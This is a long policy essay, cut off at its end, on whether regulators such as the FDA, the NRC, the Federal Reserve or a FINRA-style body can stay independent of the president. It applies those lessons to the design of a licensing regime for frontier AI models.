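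On September 8 the chief executives of nine competing vaccine makers, including Pfizer and Moderna, jointly pledged in public to apply for authorization only after a large late-stage trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective by the standards of expert regulators such as the FDA. The pledge ruled out applying earlier, even if the president offered them that shortcut.

Meanwhile FDA staff had drafted guidance on the evidence they would need to authorize a vaccine. Among other things, it asked companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the final dose, long enough for most serious side effects to appear. That wait made authorization before the election practically impossible. On September 23 Trump said that the White House might or might not approve the guidance, and that it looked political to him. White House officials objected to the two-month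 wait and held the guidance back.

The FDA got around them by publishing the criteria, which it had already told the companies to expect, in the October 6 briefing papers for a meeting of its outside vaccine committee. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, while Trump complained on Twitter of a "political hit job". Pfizer reported strong results on November 9 but did not apply until November 20, when it had the two months of data. The committee endorsed the vaccine by 17 votes to 4, and the FDA authorized it on December 11. The Washington Post reported that the president's chief of staff had told Hahn to finish that day or resign, but Hahn disputed the account.

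In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who said they would definitely or probably get vaccinated fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, then recovered to 60% in late November. The FDA's stand may have helped, but by late November the election was over and Pfizer and Moderna had announced that their vaccines were more than 90% effective, so the polls can't establish what caused the recovery.

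The episode is still good evidence that a licenser can resist a president without for-cause protection. The White House could block a document, but it couldn't make companies apply early when their customers would have distrusted the result. The timing also helped, because dismissing Hahn a few weeks before an election would have looked terrible. But a president with more time could replace the people who upheld the custom.

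### Overrides in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the new administration forced out Peter Marks, the longtime head of the FDA's vaccine center, and replaced him with Vinay Prasad, a doctor who had criticized the agency's COVID decisions. On April 1 career scientists had concluded that Novavax's COVID vaccine met the legal standard for everyone aged 12 and over, but the approval in May covered only people aged 65 and over and younger people at higher risk. The chair of the review team recorded in a memo that the change followed requests from Prasad and from the commissioner's special assistant, Tracy Beth Høeg. On May 30 Prasad narrowed the approval of a new Moderna vaccine in much the same way, in a memo he titled "Center Director Override Memo".

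Prasad reasoned that severe COVID had become less common, so even rare injuries from a vaccine could outweigh its benefit to healthy younger people. Weighing risks against benefits is partly a question of values, on which an appointee may reasonably differ from the staff. Prasad also gave his reasons in writing, and the FDA released the staff's contrary finding, so outsiders could compare the two. The health department told CBS News that it was "a distortion of the facts" to say Prasad had overruled FDA scientists, which is hard to reconcile with the title of his memo.

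On February 3, 2026, Prasad personally signed a letter refusing to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, objecting that one trial had compared it with a standard-dose flu shot instead of the best available one. Moderna protested that the FDA had not flagged this as a problem when they discussed the trial design, according to Fierce Pharma's *Moderna's mRNA flu shot mFlusiva snags FDA nod after refusal-to-file imbroglio* (2026). Sources told STAT that Prasad had overruled scientists who were preparing a review, while the health department described a "diverse set of conclusions" among the staff, CIDRAP reported in *FDA reverses course, refuses to review Moderna's application*. After Moderna went public, the FDA changed its mind, about two weeks after the letter. Its outside committee later voted unanimously for the vaccine, and the agency approved it in August.

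Høeg, who had become acting head of the drug center, intervened in the review of Tzield, Sanofi's treatment for type 1 diabetes. The drug was in a fast-track program that Commissioner Marty Makary had started in June 2025. In that program, a council of senior officials aimed to decide within one or two months on products the agency's leaders considered national priorities. The council favored approving Tzield for more patients aged 8 to 17, but Høeg objected at each of four meetings, according to a June 2026 memo by her successor, Michael Davis, which BioSpace, an industry news site, described. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) adds that she failed to document the evidence for her decisions. The FDA approved the new use in June 2026, after she had left. This was a worse kind of override than Prasad's on the COVID vaccines, because without Davis's memo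 nobody outside the agency could have weighed her reasons against the staff's.

In January, Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer reviews for years and briefly headed its drug center, said the firewall between political appointees and review decisions had broken down (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*). By November the agency had quietly shelved the fast-track voucher program. It also seems to have paused publication of its drug rejection letters (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*), which it could do without a change in law because publishing them was agency policy.

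Some politicians want political appointees to overrule career staff more often. Republican Senator Ron Johnson, who is investigating the rejection of drugs for rare diseases, told Axios in *The cloud over the FDA has not yet lifted* (2026) that career researchers seem biased toward "no" and that Makary should overrule them. Career reviewers can be too cautious, and a patient with a fatal disease may reasonably accept risks that they would not. Overrides also happened before Trump's appointees arrived. Makary often pointed out that Marks had pushed through COVID booster shots, and that two top career vaccine officials who questioned the decision ended up leaving. But the known overrides by Prasad and Høeg mostly made approval harder. They stopped or narrowed products that technical staff had been willing to let through, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did with Fable 5.

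### Did trust or approvals suffer?

Surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that Americans' confidence in the FDA to provide trustworthy information fell from 73% in September 2024 to 59% in August 2026. The share who were very confident fell from 23% to 11%. Confidence in people's own doctors barely changed, from 88% to 87%, so the decline does not just reflect a general loss of trust in medicine.

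The FDA's loss of public confidence began too early for the overrides alone to explain it. Confidence had already dropped from 74% to 67% between February 2024 and February 2025, before Prasad arrived. The National Institutes of Health, which funds research and licenses nothing, lost about as much support as the FDA over the two years. The polls probably reflect feelings about the administration as a whole more than anything that happened to Novavax.

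In a February 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, two-thirds of respondents had confidence in the career scientists at the health agencies, but only 43% had confidence in the agencies' leaders. When leaders override those scientists, the decision therefore passes to the group the public trusts less.

The number of approvals hardly changed. The FDA's drug center approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with 50 in 2024, 55 in 2023 and 37 in 2022, according to RAPS (2026), the professional society for regulatory specialists. *FDA News Recap* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the agency approved another 22 new therapies in the third quarter of 2026. The evidence on delays is mixed. *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (Becker's, 2025) cites a bank's analysis that found the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4%. But *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady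 in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (The FDA Group, 2026) cites an Endpoints News analysis of the 53 novel products the agency approved that year, which found that reviewers met nearly all their commitments. Because that analysis covered only approved products, it would not have detected any that were blocked.

Outside committees voted on only seven products in 2025, and the FDA went against three of the votes (43%). Seven votes are too few for a firm comparison with the earlier rate of 16%. In two of the three cases, the agency approved a drug that the experts had voted against. The small number of meetings may matter more than the rate of disagreement, because when the FDA doesn't ask a committee for advice, outsiders have no vote to compare with its decision.

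The agency is also short of people, with more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. Makary resigned in May, and in November the White House withdrew its nominee to succeed him. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that the agency is now on another acting commissioner and that some analysts expect it to have no permanent one for the rest of Trump's term.

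### How the NRC lost its independence

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) because the old Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC took over regulation, and promotion went to what became the Department of Energy. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to decide on reactor licenses within 18 months. The order also called for a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations, with proposed rules due within nine months and final rules within 18.

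Three weeks later, on a Friday evening, the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson by email. Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. No president had dismissed an NRC commissioner before. Hanson had grounds to call the dismissal illegal, since the for-cause clause was still on the books and *Humphrey's Executor* was still good law, but he still lost his seat.

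The commission's Republican members also had less independence. Annie Caputo had long wanted faster licensing and might have been a natural ally of the White House, but *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho 2026) reports that officials at a West Wing meeting made it clear to her that the energy secretary was in charge. She resigned that summer, citing family reasons, though two people said she was protesting or expected Trump to fire her. Much of Camacho's account rests on anonymous sources, but it is on record that the NRC's new general counsel came straight from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power and from which Congress had meant to separate the agency.

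The White House also reviews the NRC's draft rules under its February 2025 order on independent agencies. The public now sees a draft only after the commission and the White House have agreed on it, and the president settles any dispute. The review has covered even rules on storage casks and the annual rule on license fees. It can delay work that the administration wants to speed up. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule for fusion power in May 2025, but it went to the White House in July and was still there in February 2026.

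The NRC lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 employees during 2025, including many of its most senior technical experts, according to testimony cited in *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026). After Hanson's dismissal, former chairman Richard Meserve warned that people would now ask whether the NRC's safety decisions "have been infected by political considerations" (E&E News, *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership*).

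### Was the old NRC too slow?

The administration says that the independent NRC stifled the nuclear industry for decades. In March 2026 the agency issued its first construction permit for a commercial reactor in about a decade, for a novel design by TerraPower. Members of both parties had complained about the pace, and Congress passed laws in 2019 and 2024 telling the agency to modernize. *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), an article in The Regulatory Review by law scholars who criticize presidential control, partly agrees with the administration, saying that the agency's hesitancy about new technology bred a culture of dependency in the industry.

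But the last round of large reactors ran into trouble during construction, not licensing. In 2012 the NRC licensed two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The owners abandoned the Summer reactors in 2017, after the designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. The Vogtle reactors started up in 2023 and 2024, years late and billions of dollars over budget. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, blames cheap natural gas and a lack of financing, and calls the overhaul an experiment to test whether regulation was ever the obstacle. Judi Greenwald, who runs a think tank that favors new reactors, told Camacho that the NRC was already getting faster before the White House stepped in.

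TerraPower's case is inconclusive because the company applied in March 2024, more than a year before the executive order, and the NRC finished its review after the order. Slow reviews probably discouraged companies with unfamiliar designs, but they explain much less of the failure to build conventional plants.

### The NRC since Slaughter

Most of the changes at the NRC came before the ruling of June 29, 2026, so there is no obvious break at that date. In March the commission finished a new licensing path for advanced reactors, 21 months before the statutory deadline. As of August it again had five members, two of them Democrats whom Trump had not dismissed, and was reconsidering the principle that plants must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The Energy Department had dropped that principle for its own facilities in January, partly to move the NRC in the same direction.

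The agency has been slower to meet the president's deadlines. The proposed rules were due in February, but a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing came out only around the start of July (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The NRC completed its first major final rule under the order in late October, a month before all the final rules were due, according to its release *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). The rule lets reactor companies support their applications with test data from Energy Department and military demonstration projects, though they must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements.

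In November the NRC narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress created. The committee will concentrate on novel designs and significant safety issues, partly so that the agency can meet the order's deadlines, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change, and the experts may well have more useful work to do than reviewing familiar designs. But the change gives an agency under orders to hurry more say over what its independent advisers examine.

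The scholars in The Regulatory Review think that a nuclear accident is now more likely unless courts, insurers and Congress make up for the NRC's lost independence. They offer no estimate, and nobody will know for years whether they are right, because most of the reactors in question haven't been built. The loss of credibility is easier to see. After the TerraPower permit, Farber (2026) wrote in *What Happens When Trump is in Charge of Nuclear Reactor Safety?* that it was hard to give the NRC much credence, though he did not identify a flaw in the reactor.

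### What depended on dismissal, and what carries over to AI

The NRC's for-cause clause was meant to protect the commissioners' votes, along with their staggered terms and partisan balance. It never covered the budget, staff cuts or the review of draft rules, and the White House used all three while the clause was still formally in force. The FDA did not depend on such a clause but relied partly on custom, and a few appointees ended much of that custom within months. They had less power over the statutory standard of evidence, the practice of recording disagreements, and the companies that could complain.

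Companies are an uneven safeguard, though. Moderna fought a refusal that would have kept one of its products off the market, but no company will protest that its license came too easily unless it fears that customers will hold that against it, as vaccine makers did in 2020. Households don't choose which reactor supplies their electricity, so reactor companies have less to fear from a weak NRC. Insurers might apply the pressure that customers don't, and the scholars in The Regulatory Review expect them to raise premiums for operators that can't show they analyze their risks carefully.

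AI developers currently resemble reactor companies more than drug companies in this respect. Many people adopted frontier models that no agency had licensed, and most could not tell a rigorous license from a lax one. There are hints of something closer to the FDA's position, such as Anthropic's eagerness to report that CAISI's researchers had found its new safeguards strong. If hospitals or banks began to insist on a federal license, developers would have a reason to care whether the license was credible.

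The bigger difference is that AI testers have no standard comparable to a drug trial's. A drug trial has a control group, a target fixed in advance and statistical methods developed over a century, so when Prasad departed from his staff's conclusion, everyone could see what he was departing from. If AI testers got a working cyberattack in 4 of 200 attempts, a director could call that a pass or a fail without contradicting any established method, and so would never need to write an override memo. Reactor licensing is somewhat closer to AI licensing, because regulators must judge the risk of rare disasters that they can't stage as an experiment, but they can draw on well-understood physics and decades of operating records.

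Staffing would matter even more for AI because an 18-month deadline is too long for a frontier model. An understaffed laboratory with only a few weeks to work would rely on the company's own tests, much as aviation regulators let manufacturers' employees certify parts of their own aircraft. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry, so it lacks the separation from industry promotion that Congress gave the NRC in 1974.

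## Could Congress give an AI regulator the Federal Reserve's protection?

The Federal Reserve sets short-term interest rates and supervises banks, but it also writes binding rules and fines companies, as the FTC does. Yet on the day the Supreme Court ended for-cause protection at the FTC, it upheld that kind of protection for the Fed's seven governors by a 5–4 vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), this is so far the only exception to the rule that the president may dismiss senior executive officials at will. Supporters of an independent AI licenser therefore need to know whether Congress could use the same exception.

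### The case of Lisa Cook

In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. William Pulte, the head of a federal housing agency, had accused her of mortgage fraud. He said that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she claimed both a Michigan home and a Georgia home as her principal residence in documents signed two weeks apart. Lenders often charge less for a mortgage on a principal residence. Cook sued, and a district judge ordered the Fed to keep her in office while the case proceeded.

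In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court left that order in place on a narrow ground. Chief Justice Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that a law promising a fixed term and allowing dismissal only "for cause" entitles the official to hear the charge and answer it before being fired. Trump had posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" with a link to a news article, and five days later he announced that she was fired. An exchange of letters might be enough, though, and the president can try again to fire her.

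Roberts also did not decide whether the mortgage allegations are a good enough reason. He wrote that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it bears on a governor's duties. Judges may ask whether the accusation is merely a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. The Brookings commentary *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* predicts that the case against Cook will be hard to win unless new facts emerge. It cites a Reuters report that she had described the Georgia home as a vacation home in other loan documents.

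The White House is trying again to remove Lisa Cook, this time by convening a "committee of inquiry", a name Roberts had mentioned in passing in connection with a dismissal by President Taft. In November both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit while the committee works, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). ABC News's *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that the hearing is due on December 14 and that Cook has refused to appear, calling the process unfair and its outcome predetermined. Fifteen months after Trump's letter, she still has her seat and her vote. Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a nuclear commissioner, two months before he tried to fire Cook, and Hanson lost his seat even though he also had a for-cause clause.

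### Why the Fed is an exception

Roberts based the exception on history. During the Revolutionary War the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless, and it responded by chartering a bank that politicians would not run. Congress set up the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816 on similar lines. The president chose only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the rest. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the First Bank, warned that even the suspicion of political manipulation would erode its credit. Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank in 1832, and after decades of financial panics Congress created the Fed in 1913. Roberts conceded that the Fed is much more powerful than the early banks, but to him it mattered more that the Fed keeps to their principle "that monetary policy should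 not be subject to political interference".

The government had not disputed any of this. Roberts spent only a few paragraphs on the question, which he took up because Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the governors' protection is unconstitutional. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads Roberts as holding that the Fed does not exercise executive power. He never wrote that, and it would be an odd description of an agency that can fine a bank up to $1 million a day. If the exception rests on history, as Roberts wrote, supporters of an independent AI regulator would need to identify a historical predecessor for it, and arguing that its powers are mild would not help them much.

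Several justices thought the Fed exception was unprincipled. Justice Thomas accused the majority of endorsing "a contradiction", since the president alone holds the executive power and yet the Fed may use some of it independently of him. He argued that the early banks were corporations with no government power, while the Fed's Board of Governors is a federal agency. Justice Barrett, who had joined the *Slaughter* majority, asked, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" Justice Sotomayor voted to protect Cook but called the exception "ad hoc" in her *Slaughter* dissent, because the founders' wariness of political interference was not obviously limited to money.

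Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* adds that the early banks' true descendants are the Fed's twelve regional banks rather than the Board. The closest equivalent to the Board in 1791 was the Treasury secretary, who served at the president's pleasure and whom Hamilton wanted to have the power to inspect the bank. The critics seem to be right about the history. Brookings concludes that a majority simply judged political control of interest rates too dangerous, and Justice Kavanaugh came close to admitting this when he wrote that he would not risk destabilizing the economy. An exception based on a judgment about consequences could in principle expand when other consequences look as bad, but it could also disappear when a justice retires.

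### Could AI licensing earn its own exception?

The best argument for AI licensing uses Roberts's own method. He asked whether the Fed was consistent with the founders' principle, not whether it closely resembled the First Bank, and he wrote that the central bank need not be "trapped in amber". Stated broadly, the principle is that some public decisions lose their value once people suspect that politicians made them for short-term advantage. A license for a frontier model fits, because outsiders have to take it on trust, and suspicion about the Fable 5 ban was much like the suspicion that worried Hamilton. Just Security's essay imagines a future Court extending *Cook* first to bodies that mainly judge disputes, then to commissions such as the communications regulator, and perhaps eventually to every function that needs nonpartisan administration.

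Supporters could even point to an early licensing law. In 1838, after repeated boiler explosions, Congress made inspection a condition of a steamboat's license. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, who could not have a financial interest in making boilers. But the law came half a century after the founding and did not protect the inspectors from dismissal, and in 1852 Congress put presidential appointees in charge of the system.

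The broad principle would also cover the FTC, because companies and consumers want to trust antitrust decisions too. A Court that accepted it would have to abandon *Slaughter*. The narrow principle is about money and leaves AI out. The Congressional Research Service expects the justices to look for founding-era examples when they consider other officials, and no one in the 1790s licensed dangerous technology independently of the president.

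The justices' votes also suggest that the current Court would not uphold such protection. An AI regulator would presumably start with the three *Slaughter* dissenters and need two more justices. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh fully endorsed both the rule and the Fed exception, and both tied the exception to the Fed's unique role. Thomas rejects the exception, Barrett doubts it, and Alito and Gorsuch thought the Court should not have reached the question. Congress could still try, but its statute would depend on a change in the Court's membership.

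### A new Fed, or an office inside the old one

If Congress created a separate "Fed for AI" with seven governors, 14-year terms and for-cause protection, the Court would probably strike down that protection. The governors would be using executive power, like the heads of any licensing agency, and their agency would lack the Fed's historical precedent in the First Bank of the United States.

Housing the licenser inside the existing Fed looks like a better option, but the Supreme Court may not allow it. The Court let the governors keep their protection for all their current work, including bank supervision that has little to do with interest rates. But Roberts added a footnote that seems aimed at this kind of proposal. In upholding the Fed as it stands, he wrote, the Court did not suggest that Congress could give it "additional regulatory powers that are attenuated from monetary policy".

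He did not define "attenuated". Brookings uses hedge funds as a hard case, since rules on their borrowing would affect the supply of credit much as monetary policy does. Frontier models are not a hard case. AI may well change employment and prices, but so do oil and immigration, and a drilling permit is not monetary policy. The Fed could perhaps tell the banks it supervises which models they may use for sensitive work, because that would be close to its present job, but deciding whether Anthropic may release a model to the public would be far from it.

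Having the Fed license AI could also hurt the Fed. A developer that was refused a license would have reason to argue in court that the Fed's governors could not constitutionally hold the power. If a court agreed, it might take the AI powers away from the Fed, or it might let the president dismiss governors over their AI decisions. Brookings worries about that second outcome for the Fed's regulatory work in general, since a president could use a dispute over regulation as a pretext to remove a governor over a vote on interest rates. The risk to the central bank's independence is a strong reason not to have it license AI.

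When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to police lenders, it put the bureau inside the Federal Reserve System, with its own director and money from the Fed. The location did not protect the director, whom the president has been able to dismiss at will since the *Seila Law* decision of 2020.

### What Congress can still copy

Congress could still give an AI agency many of the Fed's other features while letting the president dismiss its leaders at will. As Justice Sotomayor warned in *Slaughter*, such safeguards are worth less without for-cause protection, though some lose more of their value than others.

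Long, staggered terms lose the most when officials have no protection from removal. A seat on the Fed's board normally opens every two years, so a president fills two of the seven in a four-year term and cannot expect a majority of his own appointees. Congress can write the same terms into an AI statute, but Roberts wrote in *Cook* that without protection from removal a term is only a ceiling on an official's time in office, "not a floor". A new president could remove the whole board at once. The Senate would still have to confirm the replacements, which might slow a purge, but a president can also leave seats empty or, where the law allows, fill them with acting officials.

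The Fed's regional banks are harder to copy, and perhaps should not be copied. Commercial banks own the twelve regional banks, and five of the regional presidents vote on interest rates at any time alongside the governors. An AI equivalent might be regional testing institutes owned by the developers, with some institute heads voting on licenses. Congress could let such institutes test and advise. But letting them vote on whether a rival may sell its product would raise questions about the constitutional limits on giving government power to private bodies, and the institutes would lack the Fed's long history as a justification. It would also invite regulatory capture, because frontier AI has only a handful of developers, whereas thousands of banks share ownership of the Fed's regional banks.

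Of the Fed's protections, independent funding survives *Slaughter* best. The Fed sets its own budget and funds it from interest on its investments, without an annual vote in Congress. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement for the CFPB, 7–2, because a law that names a source of money and a purpose for it counts as an appropriation. An AI agency would have no investment income, so Congress would have to give it standing funding from the Treasury or from developers' fees. Fees would make its income depend on the companies it licenses.

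The CFPB's later experience suggests that independent funding is a poor substitute for removal protection, because it does not stop a director from declining the money or Congress from cutting it by statute. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director, told the Fed that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter. That summer Congress cut the bureau's funding cap almost in half.

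Independent funding may increase the president's control. If the president can dismiss the director and Congress has given up its yearly vote on the budget, the White House loses its main rival for influence over the agency. A standing fund would probably be better used to pay for only the laboratory, leaving the rest of the agency on annual budgets. Congress could set the amount by formula and have the Treasury pay it automatically, so that no director has to ask for it. The director could still ignore the testers' findings, but would find it harder to stop the testing by cutting its funding.

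The last feature that people admire is the Fed's measurable goal of 2% inflation. The Fed chose that number itself. Congress gave it three goals: maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Nothing in *Slaughter* prevents Congress from giving an AI agency a numerical goal, but finding one is difficult.

### Does independence lower inflation?

Economists argue for keeping politicians away from interest rates because a government facing an election can push rates down for a few months of extra jobs, while the higher prices arrive after the vote. Businesses and workers learn to expect this and raise their prices and wage demands in advance, so the country ends up with more inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the logic in 1977, and in 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed leaving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation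 more than the public does. Justice Jackson made a version of this argument in her concurrence in *Cook*, relying on a brief by former Treasury secretaries and others, but gave no figures.

The best-known figures on central bank independence and inflation come from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, who compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Growth and unemployment were no worse where the bank was independent. But 16 countries is a small sample. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied up to 72 countries and found that legal independence went with lower inflation only in the rich ones. In developing countries, how often central bank governors lost their jobs predicted inflation better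 than legal independence did.

Critics doubted that independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with a strong financial industry opposed to inflation get both low inflation and an independent central bank to defend it. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have insisted on stable prices even without an independent central bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained very little about inflation once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade and past inflation.

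Later work has not settled the dispute. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies and found a real effect even after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) found that more independence went with lower inflation in 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013. Philipp Baumann, Michael Schomaker and Enzo Rossi (2021) used newer statistical methods for separating cause from correlation and found no strong support for the claim that long-lasting independence lowers inflation. Results might differ because, as Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) found, reforms worked best in countries whose politicians faced moderate constraints. They did little where rulers could ignore the law or where policy was already good.

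The evidence on the effects of political pressure is stronger. Thomas Drechsel searched archives for every recorded contact between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, and used Richard Nixon's campaign for lower rates before the 1972 election to identify the effects of pressure. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by roughly 7 or 8% in the long run and does not increase growth. Turkey's experience is cruder evidence. President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and demanded rate cuts, and inflation passed 85% in October 2022, though a worldwide rise in energy prices contributed. There are good grounds to think that political pressure on a central bank does harm, but it is less certain that statutory protection prevents that pressure.

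### Why the result may not carry over to AI

Researchers could argue about this because everyone agrees on how to measure inflation. Statisticians publish it every month, and if a central bank fails, its failure shows within a year or two. AI licensing has no comparable measure. If a licensed model causes no disaster, the regulator may have been careful, or a disaster may have been unlikely anyway. If the regulator refuses a model that would have been harmless, nobody sees the mistake. Counting reported incidents would mostly measure how diligently people report them. An insulated AI regulator could therefore be too strict or too lax for years without anyone being able to prove it.

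Presidents also nearly always want the Fed to lower rates, so Rogoff's remedy of appointing someone with the opposite bias makes sense. Political pressure on AI licensing can go in either direction. A president might rush approval of a favored company's model, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick used his power to stop a model. A regulator chosen for excessive caution would resist pressure to approve models but give in to pressure to block them.

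The Fed also has powerful supporters. *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*, an article on the political science site Good Authority, credits the Fed's resilience partly to support from investors and from members of Congress such as Republican Senator Thom Tillis. In late 2025 the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over his testimony about a building renovation. It dropped the case in April 2026, reportedly because at least one Republican senator would not otherwise vote to advance the nomination of Powell's successor. Bond investors also react within minutes to a threat against the Fed, and governments notice when borrowing costs rise. An AI regulator would lack this market protection because no market prices the integrity of AI tests.

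The British system may be a better guide than the American one. Since 1997 the elected government has set the inflation target and the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate to reach it. When inflation misses the 2% target by more than a percentage point, the bank's governor must write an open letter explaining why. For AI, politicians would decide how much risk the public should accept, and insulated testers would decide whether a model stays within that limit. But the limit would have to be a number that means the same thing for each new model. If politicians could only tell the testers to prevent "unreasonable risk", the testers would be setting the limit as well as judging whether models stay within it.

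## Could an industry-funded body modeled on FINRA hold the licensing power?

If Congress can't protect the heads of a government agency from dismissal, it could give the licensing power to a self-regulatory organization, a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the summer of 2026, the head of Google DeepMind and the treasury secretary both backed something like a FINRA for AI. Part of the appeal after *Slaughter* is that the president can't directly dismiss a private corporation's directors.

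### How FINRA works

FINRA is a nonprofit corporation funded by brokers' membership fees. By its own count, it oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. Since 1983, Congress has generally required securities firms to belong to such a body. FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm.

To adopt a new rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. By law, the SEC has 45 days to decide and can extend that to 240. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative, though it seldom does. An approved rule binds every member, including those that opposed it.

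FINRA's staff inspect firms' books and bring charges when they find violations. A hearing panel, usually a FINRA lawyer and two people from the industry, can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Because a broker can hardly do business outside FINRA, expulsion works much like the loss of a license.

FINRA decides who may sell securities, but it does not decide whether each new stock is safe to sell. A body that had to approve or reject each frontier model before release would be making a type of decision that FINRA rarely makes, and making it about a few very large companies.

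### What the 2026 proposals would do

Writing in Lawfare in April 2026, Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed a supervised self-regulatory organization for AI. Google adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version on July 14.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body funded mostly by industry, with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks, and work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on tests relevant to national security. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, any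 model, foreign or domestic, would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States, which would amount to a licensing requirement.

Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger becomes serious enough. Competitors who agree to hold back products normally risk an antitrust suit, so Congress would probably have to grant an exemption.

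Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his rivals Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI share his basic framework of independent testing and a single body that can limit access to models it deems too dangerous. But the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had said on July 5 that the administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

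Later that month, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), left open who would pay for the regulator, what tests it would run and what the SEC would do. It described the plan as closer to the voluntary reviews in Trump's June order than to the Fable 5 ban, so Bessent may never have intended the regulator to issue licenses.

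The plan then seems to have lost momentum. Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On September 29 the White House instead announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

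Self-policing of this kind lacks the features that make FINRA a regulator, above all compulsory membership and a supervisor that can overrule it. On December 2, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still described federal AI policy as a pile of workarounds and asked Congress for a new expert agency.

An executive order could not have created a true FINRA for AI, because the president needs a statute to compel private companies to join and obey a private body. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests starting with a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield cooperating companies from antitrust suits. The government could then buy AI only from developers that met the body's standards. That would put commercial pressure on developers, but one that didn't need federal contracts could still release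 a model that failed those standards.

### Why a private regulator needs a public supervisor

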